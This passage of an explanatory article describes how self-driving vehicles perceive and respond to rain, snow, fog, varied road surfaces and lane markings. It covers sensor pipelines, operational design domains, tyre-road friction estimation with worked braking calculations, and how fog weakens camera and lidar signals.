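# How self-driving vehicles cope with wet roads, varied surfaces and differing lane markings

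## What varies on the road and where it affects a driving system

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. Rain makes roads slippery, snow hides the lane lines, surfaces change from asphalt to gravel, and the colour and pattern of the lines differ between countries. Experienced drivers adjust to most of this out of habit, but a self-driving vehicle relies on its sensors, its software and the data developers used to train it.

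People use "self-driving" for two different products. An automated driving system is hardware and software that drives without a person having to watch the road. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, sometimes for a whole journey, but a person must supervise it and take over when it goes wrong. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines automated driving systems as those at Levels 3 to 5, which perform the complete driving task, and calls those at Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems". At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request.

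Much of the public evidence comes from two American companies. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) and radar (which measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves). Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles as of February. Tesla relies on cameras alone, a choice that engineers still argue about, and offers both driver assistance and driverless taxis. Customers use its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in their own cars and remain responsible while they use it, whereas Tesla takes responsibility for rides in its Robotaxi service, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi’s biggest weather problem* (2026). Robotaxi had covered nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026,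 according to company figures in UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Waymo's driverless total is about a hundred times as large, even though it is the older figure.

In bad weather, it matters a lot whether a car has a supervising driver, who can notice a smeared windscreen and do something about it. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its software therefore has to detect the smear.

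### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car with cameras and lidar is driving down a city street at 50 km/h, with a cyclist 30 metres ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. One camera frame and one lidar scan pass through the chain roughly as follows.

A camera frame is a grid of pixels, 17 million in Waymo's current cameras. It captures enough colour and texture to show a traffic light or a painted line, but contains no direct measurement of distance. A lidar scan is a cloud of points in space. For each point, the sensor sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels 60 metres in 200 nanoseconds, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds has made a round trip to something 30 metres away. Software then matches the points to the pixels that show the same spot, a step called sensor fusion.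 The system can then use the pixels to tell that an object looks like a cyclist and the points to locate it.

The next step is perception, in which a neural network (a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples) classifies objects, marks the lane lines and drivable area, and estimates how fast everything is moving. At the same time, the system works out the car's position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, so many systems find the car's location and heading by matching the scan to a high-definition map, which stores detailed data on lanes, lines and kerbs.

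The prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. For example, it may predict that a cyclist will ride straight on or pull out around a parked van. The planning module uses these forecasts to compute a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. The trajectory might have the car slow down, move half a metre left and pass the cyclist. Control software then turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The system has to repeat all these steps rapidly because at 50 km/h the car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

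Engineers write much less of the chain by hand than they used to. In early systems, programmers even chose what to store about each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a vehicle, for which they might store its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. By 2021, Waymo was already using learned models in perception, behaviour prediction and planning (Waymo, 2021). Engineers still typically program the geometry that links points to pixels, the controllers that operate the pedals and steering, and safety checks on the result.

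Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor data to driving output. The model proposes a trajectory, and the training software compares it with what a good driver did. The software then uses the error to adjust the whole network, from the layers that process pixels to those that produce the path. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

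Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that developers can train a system this way and still keep separate modules. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term in the same sense. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three large parts: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data quickly, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that predicts other road users and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Waymo does not specify there whether the checks are hand-written rules or another learned model.

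Whether a driving system is modular or end-to-end affects how it handles an unfamiliar road. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that modular systems are prone to compounding errors and to information bottlenecks between modules. For example, if a perception module passes on only a list of vehicles, people and lane lines, a dark sheen on the asphalt never reaches the planner unless an engineer has added a category for it. An end-to-end model can carry information about the sheen in its internal numbers, but only if its training data included enough wet roads where people drove differently because of the sheen. It is also harder to check whether an end-to-end model has learned this, because engineers can compare a list of objects with the actual scene much more easily than a long string of unlabelled numbers.

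### Four kinds of variation

Variations on the road can be grouped by where they occur: on the surface, in the surface itself, in the markings painted on it, and in the air above it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead groups changes by origin, into environment, sensor and object. For roads, grouping by place is more useful because a change in each place affects a driving system at different points. "Snow" is too broad a category for this purpose. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) treats snow as a spectrum that includes falling flakes, covered or icy road surfaces and roadside banks, and each of these is a different problem for the car.

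| What varies | Sensing | Recognising and locating | Predicting, planning and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the surface: water, snow, ice, mud | Glare from wet roads; dirt thrown onto lenses | Lines and kerbs disappear; water hides the depth of a hole | Less grip, so longer braking and gentler turns |
| The surface itself: asphalt, concrete, gravel, potholes | Vibration on rough roads | Seams and repairs resemble lines; gravel roads lack clear edges | Grip differs; the car must slow for holes or steer around them |
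| Painted markings: worn, missing, doubled, foreign | Worn paint returns less light | Wrong or missing lane; mismatch with the map | A sound plan for the wrong lane |
| In the air: rain, spray, fog, falling snow | Blurred frames; scattered laser light | Distant objects appear late or not at all | Less time to react; other drivers behave differently |

Rain belongs in several rows at once. If the car meets the cyclist in a downpour, drops on the lens blur the camera frame, and spray from the car in front reflects some laser pulses before they reach her. The water film reflects headlights and covers the paint, so the lane line fades from the image. The film also reduces the tyres' grip, so the car should start braking earlier, even though its sensors are likely to detect her later. Waymo's cars carry microphones to locate sirens, and *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy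 roads?* (Gordon, 2026) lists muffled audio among rain's effects. A test that blurs the camera image but leaves the tyres on dry asphalt would miss how these effects combine.

Weather can also affect the prediction step by changing how other people behave, as when they leave larger gaps or swerve around puddles. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses a motion-forecasting dataset whose test portion adds rain, sleet and snow, along with two cities absent from the training portion, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The paper aims to detect such changes, so its set-up does not by itself measure how much worse forecasts get in the rain.

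### Where a system may drive and what its data cover

No company lets its cars drive in every combination of these conditions. Each automated driving system has an operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using SAE's definition, describes as the operating conditions under which the system "is specifically designed to function". Only a Level 5 system would have an unlimited domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and road conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting.

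A street can therefore be inside the domain in the morning and outside it by the afternoon. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, half a year after recalling nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven into flooded roads. Waymo had opened in Denver in September but was still testing its vehicles in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

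People specify an operational design domain in writing, but what a model has learned depends on its training data, so the two may not match. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Write $x$ for the input (the image) and $y$ for the correct answer (say, "cyclist"). In covariate shift, the simplest case, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the image, stays the same. A cyclist at night is still a cyclist, but the pixels are unlike those in the training set. The obvious remedy is to add more night images to the training data.

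Black ice can look almost exactly like a damp road, so two nearly identical images may go with very different braking distances. If a model is trained on damp roads and the car then drives in frost, the distribution of braking distances for a given image, $p(y \mid x)$, has changed. Training on more images of the same kind would make the model's predictions appropriately uncertain, but the model would need another type of measurement to distinguish ice from water.

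Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three ways a model can fall short. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may never learn it because only a handful of training images contain it. A model can also fail on a sign because of how its developers set up the training, even when the images were adequate. Similarly, a company can list "rain" in its domain and still have hardly any recordings of heavy rain at night on new concrete, a gap that the written limits would not reveal.

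Gaps like this are hard to close because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If a thousand different situations each occur once in a million miles, a car encounters one of them about every thousand miles. Road conditions combine to produce such situations. Five states of the surface (dry, wet, flooded, snowy, icy), four surface types, four states of the markings and four of the air give 320 combinations, without counting darkness, speed or traffic. Some of those cannot occur, and many of the rest are harmless, but nobody has equal amounts of data on all of them. In October 2025 Waymo reported tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with over 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even if every snowy mile had been autonomous, which Waymo did not claim, that would be less than one mile in a thousand.

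Developers broadly agree that more experience helps, but disagree about which kind. Waymo maintains that neither simulation nor human driving can replace real miles with its system fully in charge, though it also simulates conditions as rare as snow in New Orleans. Nebot and Berrio Perez put more weight on modelling. They argue that imitating human drivers leaves a system weak in rare situations, because there are few examples to learn from, and that further training on collected edge cases and simulated scenes can make up for this, within limits that include how realistic the simulation is. Gordon reports that experts expect the sensors to adjust to wet conditions once the cars have experience of them, although it is the software that can adjust, and experience won't stop a drop of water on a camera lens from blurring the image. Hodge and colleagues caution that some of the data that safety-critical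 systems need may be too expensive or too dangerous to collect. It remains disputed whether enough data and detailed enough modelling can cover the rare conditions, or whether in some of them the only safe course will be to slow down, stop or stay off the road.

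## Estimating how much the road will grip

Tyres can push against the road only so hard before they slide, and this limit determines how quickly a car can stop and how sharply it can turn. Engineers express the limit as the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load on the tyre. If a tyre carries 4,000 newtons, roughly a quarter of the weight of a family car, it can brake with up to 3,200 newtons at μ = 0.8 but only 400 at μ = 0.1.

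On a smooth, dry road, most of the grip comes from adhesion, a molecular bond between rubber and road. *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* describes this bond as strongly dependent on any water or snow between them. The rubber also deforms around the stones in the surface and loses energy as it springs back, which resists sliding. On wet roads, adhesion weakens as the car goes faster, so a coarse surface texture matters more at motorway speeds. Snow and ice shear under the tyre, so their strength limits the grip.

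### Slip, and how much grip to expect

A tyre has to slip a little to produce any force at all. Under braking, the wheel turns slightly too slowly for the car's speed, and the tread stretches against the road. For a wheel of radius $R$ turning at angular speed $\omega$ on a car moving at speed $v$, the braking slip is

$$s = \frac{v - R\omega}{v}$$

A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. If the car moves at 20 m/s and the tread at 19 m/s, the slip is 0.05.

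Braking force rises steeply with slip, reaches a peak, and then falls as more of the tread slides. Burckhardt's formula, a common description of this curve, gives the braking force $F$ as a fraction of the load $N$:

$$\frac{F}{N} = c_1\left(1 - e^{-c_2 s}\right) - c_3 s$$

The constants depend on the tyre and the surface. With one published set for dry asphalt ($c_1 = 1.28$, $c_2 = 24.0$, $c_3 = 0.52$), the curve peaks at 1.17 at 17% slip and falls to 0.76 when the wheel locks. The height of the peak is μ, which for wet asphalt is 0.80, at 13% slip. Anti-lock brakes repeatedly release and reapply pressure to keep the wheel near the peak, because a locked wheel brakes less and cannot steer.

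Braking and turning share the same grip. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) models the largest available sideways force on a tyre as $\sqrt{(\mu N)^2 - F^2}$, where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the load on the tyre and F is the braking force. With μ = 0.5, a braking force of 0.3 times the load leaves 0.4 times the load for turning. A car that brakes hard for a cyclist therefore has less grip left to steer around them.

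The table below gives typical values. The peak and sliding values come from HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients* and the traction coefficients from Engineering ToolBox. Both are general reference websites, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Surface | Peak μ | Sliding value | Traction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt or concrete | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
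| Wet asphalt | 0.50–0.70 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.6 |
| Wet concrete | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Gravel | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.6–0.7 dry, 0.3–0.5 wet |
| Snow | 0.20 (hard-packed) | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Ice | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.2 dry, 0.1 wet |

The two sites disagree noticeably about wet concrete. Teconer (2022), a Finnish consultancy, gives a dry road a friction coefficient of 0.80 ± 0.10, depending on the tyre and the condition of the surface. The coefficient also falls with speed. Engineering ToolBox lists 0.85 for a new tyre on dry asphalt at 50 km/h and 0.75 at 130 km/h.

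### What a wrong value costs

If all the tyres brake at their limit, the total braking force on a car of mass $m$ is $\mu m g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of $\mu g$, so a heavy car and a light one need the same distance on the same surface with equally good tyres. A car that slows steadily from speed $v$ to a stop covers

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

A vehicle braking from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) needs about 20 m to stop when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, 33 m at 0.5, 82 m at 0.2 and 163 m at 0.1.

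A planner usually has to solve the problem the other way round. It has a length of clear road $D$ and must choose a speed from which the car can stop within it, including the distance it covers during a delay $t$ before the brakes act. Setting $vt + v^2/(2\mu g)$ equal to $D$ and solving for the speed gives

$$v = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2D}{\mu g}} - t\right)$$

If a vehicle has 50 m of clear road ahead and takes half a second to start braking, its highest safe speed is about 24 m/s (88 km/h) at a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 and 13 m/s (47 km/h) at 0.2.

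Suppose the planner uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2. The car approaches an obstacle at 24 m/s, brakes as hard as the road allows, and is still travelling at 21 m/s (76 km/h) when it hits. Much smaller errors are also dangerous. If the planner uses 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Underestimating grip makes the car unnecessarily slow. If the planner uses 0.2 on a dry road, the car drives at little more than half the speed it safely could.

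Zhou and colleagues demonstrated both errors in a simulation on a 2.4 km test track. The car drove 23 m on a surface with μ = 1.0 and then reached a long stretch with μ = 0.3. A planner with a fixed value of 1.0 crashed after 200 m, and one with a fixed value of 0.6 crashed after 262 m. A planner fixed at 0.3 completed the lap in 202.7 seconds, while one that updated its estimate during the drive took 153.2 seconds. The planners were all designed to finish quickly, so a taxi in traffic would probably lose less time by driving cautiously.

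Automatic emergency braking in production cars assumes a dry surface when it calculates the time to a collision, according to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026). Manufacturers chose this assumption to avoid false alarms, but it means the system may brake too late on ice.

### When the tyre floats

None of these calculations apply when water lifts the tyre off the road, which is called aquaplaning or hydroplaning. A rolling tyre has to push water out through its tread grooves and past its edges. As speed rises, it has less time to do so, and a wedge of water builds up under the front of the contact patch. Once the wedge reaches the back of the patch, the tyre rides on water and the driver or computer can hardly steer or brake. Aquaplaning starts at lower speeds in deeper water and on tyres with shallower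 tread.

Walter Horne, who studied aircraft tyres at NASA, found a simple rule for the speed at which a tyre floats completely:

$$v_{\text{mph}} \approx 10.35\sqrt{p_{\text{psi}}}$$

Here $p$ is the inflation pressure. The tyre floats roughly when the water's pressure on it can carry the load, which happens close to the inflation pressure. Because the water's pressure grows with the square of the speed, the speed at which the tyre floats grows with the square root of $p$. The rule gives about 59 mph (94 km/h) at 32 psi and 52 mph at 25 psi.

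Horne's rule doesn't account for the depth of the water or the tread. It applies when there is more water than the tread can drain, so a car with good tyres on a thin film of water can exceed the speed it predicts without floating. But a tyre loses much of its grip well before it floats completely, and the shape of the contact patch can lower the critical speed, so a planner shouldn't treat 59 mph as a safe limit. Cars can measure their tyre pressure, but a camera can't measure the water's depth because it sees only the surface. This is also a problem when a flooded stretch may be too deep to cross.

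### Measuring grip through the wheels

Modern cars measure wheel speed, acceleration, steering angle and engine torque. Software can use these signals to estimate the slip and force at each tyre, which gives a point on the friction curve. In ordinary driving, however, all the points lie near the bottom of the curve, where different surfaces look much the same.

When a car brakes gently, at a tenth of $g$, the published constants for Burckhardt's formula give a slip of about 0.35% on dry asphalt, 0.37% on wet asphalt and 0.77% on snow. At 50 km/h, the difference between dry and wet amounts to about 4 millimetres per second of wheel speed. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, simulated typical car sensors and gave the satellite speed readings a standard error of 100 millimetres per second. Averaging many readings reduces the error, but the surface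 may have changed by the time the software has enough of them.

Snow stands out more clearly. Researchers have long tried to identify surfaces from the slope of this lower part of the curve, called the slip slope. Ojala cautions that estimates of the slope are noisy and that it does not always correlate with μ. Hariharan and colleagues point out that tyre temperature, wear and pressure also affect the slope.

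Ojala compared nine estimation methods on a simulated car that drove over patches of differing friction. Four standard estimators used Kalman filters, which predict the car's motion from a model and correct the prediction with each new measurement. Their estimates of μ were off by 0.26 to 0.29 on average. When Ojala made them ignore moments with too little slip to be informative, the average error fell to between 0.10 and 0.14. Even so, an overestimate of 0.10 was enough to cause the 32 km/h collision in the example above.

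Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, had an average error of 0.05, but it works only after the drive. From the recording, it keeps the moments when slip exceeded 15%. It then takes the highest ratios of force to load in each 20 m of road and fits a smooth curve through them. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply so that its tyres often reached their limit. Ojala expects the method to do worse on natural driving, and a careful robotaxi might go a long way without reaching 15% slip.

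Hariharan and colleagues, two of whom work for the tyre maker Goodyear, used machine learning to try to learn more about grip from ordinary cruising. They recorded about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads, mostly public ones, in an electric car with winter tyres. They used an optical sensor to label dry or damp surfaces "grip" and snow or ice "slip". One model used four quantities that engineers had already linked to slipperiness, such as how fast the slip ratio changes, calculated over 4 seconds. The other was a neural network that received 2 seconds of raw signals from 13 channels and could detect patterns of vibration in them.

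The four-quantity model recognised 98% of the grip windows and 92% of the slip windows, so it classed about one slippery window in twelve as grippy. The neural network scored 98.9% and 89.0%. These figures are probably too favourable. Hariharan and colleagues started a new window every tenth of a second and split the windows at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Neighbouring 4-second windows share 3.9 seconds of data, so many test windows were nearly identical to training windows. The researchers acknowledge this possible data leak. They also tried both models on separate drives and saw few false snow warnings on dry roads, but they did not calculate error rates.

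To stop the models' output from flickering, the software waits for a run of consistent results, which delays detection by around 3 seconds. This delay is another limitation in traffic, because a car at 40 mph travels 54 m in that time.

The study also left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave so similarly on wet and dry asphalt at low slip. This is a large omission. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (Sutter, Sulia and colleagues, 2025) cites US government figures that attribute 21% of crashes between 2007 and 2016 to weather. Wet pavement accounted for 70% of the weather-related crashes, and snow or slush for 16%.

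### Looking ahead with a camera

Wheel measurements only describe the road already under the car. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) notes that slip-based methods detect a change in friction only after it has disturbed the car's motion. If a camera detects an icy patch 50 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 3.6 seconds to slow down. But the camera doesn't measure friction directly, so the software has to infer μ from how the surface looks.

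Most camera systems sort images into classes. *RoadFormer* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) trained a neural network on RSCD, a dataset of one million road images. Each image has one of six friction labels: dry, wet, covered in water, fresh snow, melted snow or ice. Images without snow or ice also have a material label (asphalt, concrete, gravel or mud), and those of asphalt or concrete have one of three grades of unevenness. Together these labels make 27 classes, such as smooth wet asphalt.

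The standard-sized version of RoadFormer classified 92.5% of the test images correctly, but its mean recall was only 83.3%. Mean recall is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. When Wang and colleagues merged the classes into dry, wet, water, snow and ice, both figures rose to 96.5%. The network often confused dry roads with wet ones and wet roads with water-covered ones. Wang and colleagues attributed some of this to the people who labelled the images, since there is no sharp line between the classes. Confusing a wet road with a water-covered one could be serious, because the difference affects the risk of aquaplaning.

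The first 370,000 images in RSCD covered about 240 km of road, an average of one every 65 cm. Consecutive images must look very similar, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they separated the test images from the rest. If neighbouring images ended up in both sets, the 92.5% partly reflects how well the network recognises stretches of road it was trained on.

Sutter and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They had 21,653 labelled images from 45 roadside cameras in New York State and sorted the weather-related ones into five classes: severe snow, snow, wet, dry and poor visibility. An image network alone reached 80.8% accuracy when they shuffled the images so that every camera appeared in both training and validation data, but only 69.1% on cameras left out of training. The gap may be smaller for a moving car, because a fixed camera has the same background in every image,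 but it is a good reason to distrust a score from shuffled images.

They also removed half of the cameras from the dataset to measure how much the extra data had helped. With weather forecasts added to the images, performance fell by 3.2 percentage points on unseen cameras but only 0.1 on familiar ones. This supports the view that more data from new places improves performance in unfamiliar conditions. Adding the same number of images from the old cameras would presumably have helped much less.

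### Gravel, potholes and rough roads

Surface material and damage are easier to see than friction. Demetgul and Lazarova-Molnar (2025), in *Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification*, used one phone as a camera and another to record vertical vibration. They distinguished asphalt, damaged asphalt, gravel, damaged gravel and paving with about 96% accuracy from camera images, and their best networks did about as well from vibration. They propose using vibration when fog or darkness makes the camera unreliable.

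All their recordings came from a few roads around a campus in Karlsruhe, though. In the example they show, the car drove at 10 km/h on gravel, 30 km/h on paving and 50 km/h on asphalt. If speed varied with surface like this across all the recordings, the vibration model may have learned to recognise the speed rather than the surface.

Another drawback of vibration is that the car can detect a pothole only once a wheel hits it. As the wheel falls and rebounds, the load on the tyre drops briefly, which reduces the available braking force even though the μ of the surrounding asphalt is unchanged. It is therefore better to brake before the hole than in it. A planner could use RSCD's unevenness grades to anticipate a rough road, but a label such as "severe" does not give a hole's depth or exact position.

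Loose gravel behaves differently from asphalt once the tyre slides. According to HPWizard, its sliding friction is close to its peak friction because the stones slide over one another, which gives less friction than rubber on stone. Engineering ToolBox lists friction coefficients of 0.6–0.7 for dry rolled gravel and 0.3–0.5 for wet, so rain can roughly halve the grip. A planner that receives only the label "gravel" would not know which range to use.

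### Why "wet" is not a value of μ

The label "wet asphalt" also covers a wide range of grip. From 40 mph, a car needs about 23 m to stop at μ = 0.7 and 33 m at μ = 0.5, both within HPWizard's range for that surface. Some roads have even less grip. *Why measure surface friction?*, published by ASFT, a maker of friction testers, says that poor grip outside winter, particularly on wet roads, occurs mainly because traffic gradually polishes the stones and leaves a residue of rubber. *Road surface friction and motorcycling* (2023) warns that a road can have much less grip than its normal appearance suggests, and lists manhole covers, painted markings and bitumen that has seeped to the surface among the causes of lost grip.

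Polished asphalt is hard for a camera to identify because the texture that provides grip in the wet is partly too fine to see from a moving car. Polished and unpolished asphalt may also have the same sheen when wet. Black ice is even harder to identify because it is transparent and the dark asphalt shows through. Identifying ice correctly would still not be enough to estimate grip, because the friction of ice varies. Teconer expects a friction value above 0.40 on a millimetre of soft ice that contains de-icing chemical, while hard ice may have a value of only 0.10. The braking distance from 40 mph is 41 m at 0.40 and 163 m at 0.10.

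A network can also be trained to output a friction value directly. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (Ojala and Seppänen, 2023) does this for winter roads with SIWNet, a network trained on camera images paired with readings from a road friction sensor. SIWNet also produces a range around each estimate. Training penalises narrow ranges when the estimate is badly wrong, and ranges that are wider than necessary. A friction value with a range is more useful to a planner than a label alone, provided the sensor readings match the grip the car's own tyres would have.

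Hjort, Bruzelius and Kharrazi write in *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values* that data on available friction in natural conditions are sparse, and that this holds back learned estimators. They are trying to convert readings from standard road-monitoring equipment into values for a particular car tyre. The Swedish road research institute VTI also says tyre friction is difficult to measure because it depends on so many factors. Collecting a million photographs of wet roads is fairly easy, but finding the true friction coefficient for each one requires somebody to brake or skid a tyre at that spot before conditions change.

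### Weather stations, forecasts and other cars

Weather data from outside the car can help when the camera image is ambiguous. A road that looks wet may be icy at −3 °C but almost certainly isn't at 12 °C. Sutter and colleagues used a second model to combine the output of their image network with six forecast variables, including temperature, humidity and recent precipitation. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 80.7% on images from cameras not used in training, and by about half as much on images from familiar cameras. The forecast seems to help most when the images are least like the training data.

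Forecasts are coarse, however. Their forecast had a 3 km grid, which can miss a shaded bend or a bridge that freezes when the rest of the road doesn't. Roadside weather stations can measure surface temperature and the thickness of any water or snow, but their cost limits how many a road authority can install. Different friction sensors also tend to agree less on slippery roads than on grippy ones.

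Other cars can fill some of the gaps. If one car skids on a bend and reports the place, the next can slow down before reaching it. This is the main use Ojala proposes for FrictionMap, and it suits the method well because one car's hard braking reveals the limit of grip for every car behind. But a report soon goes out of date as rain falls, salt dissolves ice or the road refreezes, and the following car may have different tyres. A shared map should therefore store the time and uncertainty of each estimate along with its value.

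Waymo says that each of its cars works as a mobile weather station and shares the conditions it finds with the rest of the fleet in the same city. Waymo does not specify whether the cars share friction values or only descriptions such as "icy".

### Planning with an uncertain estimate

*Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification* turns the camera's class probabilities into a single expected value of μ. Suppose the software gives a 70% chance of wet asphalt with μ = 0.6 and a 30% chance of ice with μ = 0.1. The average is

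$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

Neither surface has this average value. With 50 m of clear road and the same half-second delay, a planner that used it would allow a speed of about 19 m/s (68 km/h). If the road were icy, the car would reach the obstacle at around 60 km/h. The racing study starts with the average and then corrects it using measurements from the tyres. This is reasonable on a track, but the correction comes too late for a car that has to stop for a pedestrian.

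A safer approach is to plan for a low value that the true μ is unlikely to fall below. If the planner accepts at most a 5% risk of overestimating the grip, a 30% chance of ice means it must assume μ = 0.1 and slow to 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). If a thermometer reading then makes ice very unlikely, the car can speed up again. Without good extra measurements like this, it would have to drive slowly whenever the road looks dark and shiny.

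This works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. In Ojala's simulation, each method's range around its estimate should have contained the true value about 68% of the time. For two of the standard estimators, it did so only 8 or 9% of the time, so a planner that used the lower end of those ranges would have had almost no protection. FrictionMap's ranges contained the true value 75% of the time, and the ranges from estimators that ignored uninformative moments did so almost 90% of the time. These ranges were somewhat too wide, which is better for braking than being too narrow.

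The planner also needs a way to respond when its estimate is wrong. The adaptive version that Zhou and colleagues tested began with μ = 1.0, the same value that made a fixed planner crash on the slippery stretch. Its software monitors how much the tyre force rises as slip increases. When the force hardly rises, the tyre is close to its peak force, so the software stops fitting the friction curve and lowers the estimated grip step by step. It raises the estimate again as the car brakes and accelerates on better surfaces. The simulated car stayed within its lane for the whole lap, and its largest sideways error was 0.77 m.

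That result has limits, too. The car started at 45 km/h with nothing in its way, so it had room to detect the error. The mathematical guarantee on its speed control also assumes that friction stays within a known range. The minimum μ in the tests was 0.2, but the tables list ice at 0.1.

Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, based on what the car "sees (and feels)" and how other road users behave. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. The company also practises loss of traction on ice at closed test sites. It does not report how accurately the system recognises ice, how soon it detects a loss of traction or how much the car then slows.

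## Seeing through rain, spray, fog and snow, and noticing when the sensors cannot

A camera can help estimate grip only while it has a clear view of the road. Rain, fog, snow and low sun spoil that view, but they affect lidar and radar differently because each sensor relies on a different kind of wave. A camera collects visible light from the sun, street lamps and headlights. A lidar emits its own light, usually infrared with a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre. Car radar emits radio waves about 4 millimetres long.

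Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. They scatter light strongly, but radar wavelengths are hundreds of times the droplets' width, so radar waves pass through with little loss. Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain scatters some of a radar's signal.

Fog reduces the contrast in a camera's image. The droplets scatter part of the light coming from a car ahead and scatter daylight into the lens from other directions, so the car and the road around it fade towards the same grey. At night, the headlights light up the fog. Falling snow has a similar effect, and once it settles, the road and the verge are nearly the same colour.

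Glare affects cameras because they can record only a limited range of brightness in one frame. When the sun is low, the pixels around it reach their maximum value, and a vehicle in that part of the image disappears. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then shaded parts of the road turn almost black. A wet road adds to the glare by reflecting the sun, or headlights at night.

A drop of water on a camera lens is too close to be in focus. It bends the light and smears a patch of the image, and the patch stays in place while the scene moves behind it. Wipers help clear the view for cameras behind the windscreen, but cameras on the sides and rear need another way to remove water and mud.

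### A laser pulse in fog

Fog is the easiest of these conditions to describe with a formula. Its extinction coefficient, α, is the rate at which it removes light from a beam. After a distance $d$, a fraction $e^{-\alpha d}$ of the light is still travelling in its original direction. Meteorologists define visibility, $V$, as the distance at which this fraction falls to 5%, or one twentieth, which gives

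$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\alpha} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) uses the exact form, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the rounded one. When visibility is 100 m, α is about 0.03 per metre.

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. In the model from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), which later studies reuse, fog therefore multiplies the echo from a target at distance $R$ by $e^{-2\alpha R}$. For a car 50 m away, this is

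$$e^{-2 \times 0.03 \times 50} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

so about 5% of the light survives the return trip. The table compares this with the contrast that remains for a camera, whose light crosses the fog only once on its way from the object.

| Distance to the object | Contrast left for a camera | Laser light left after the return trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
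| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

These percentages don't show that cameras work better than lidar in fog, because a lidar can detect a very faint echo, while a camera needs enough contrast to distinguish a grey car from grey fog.

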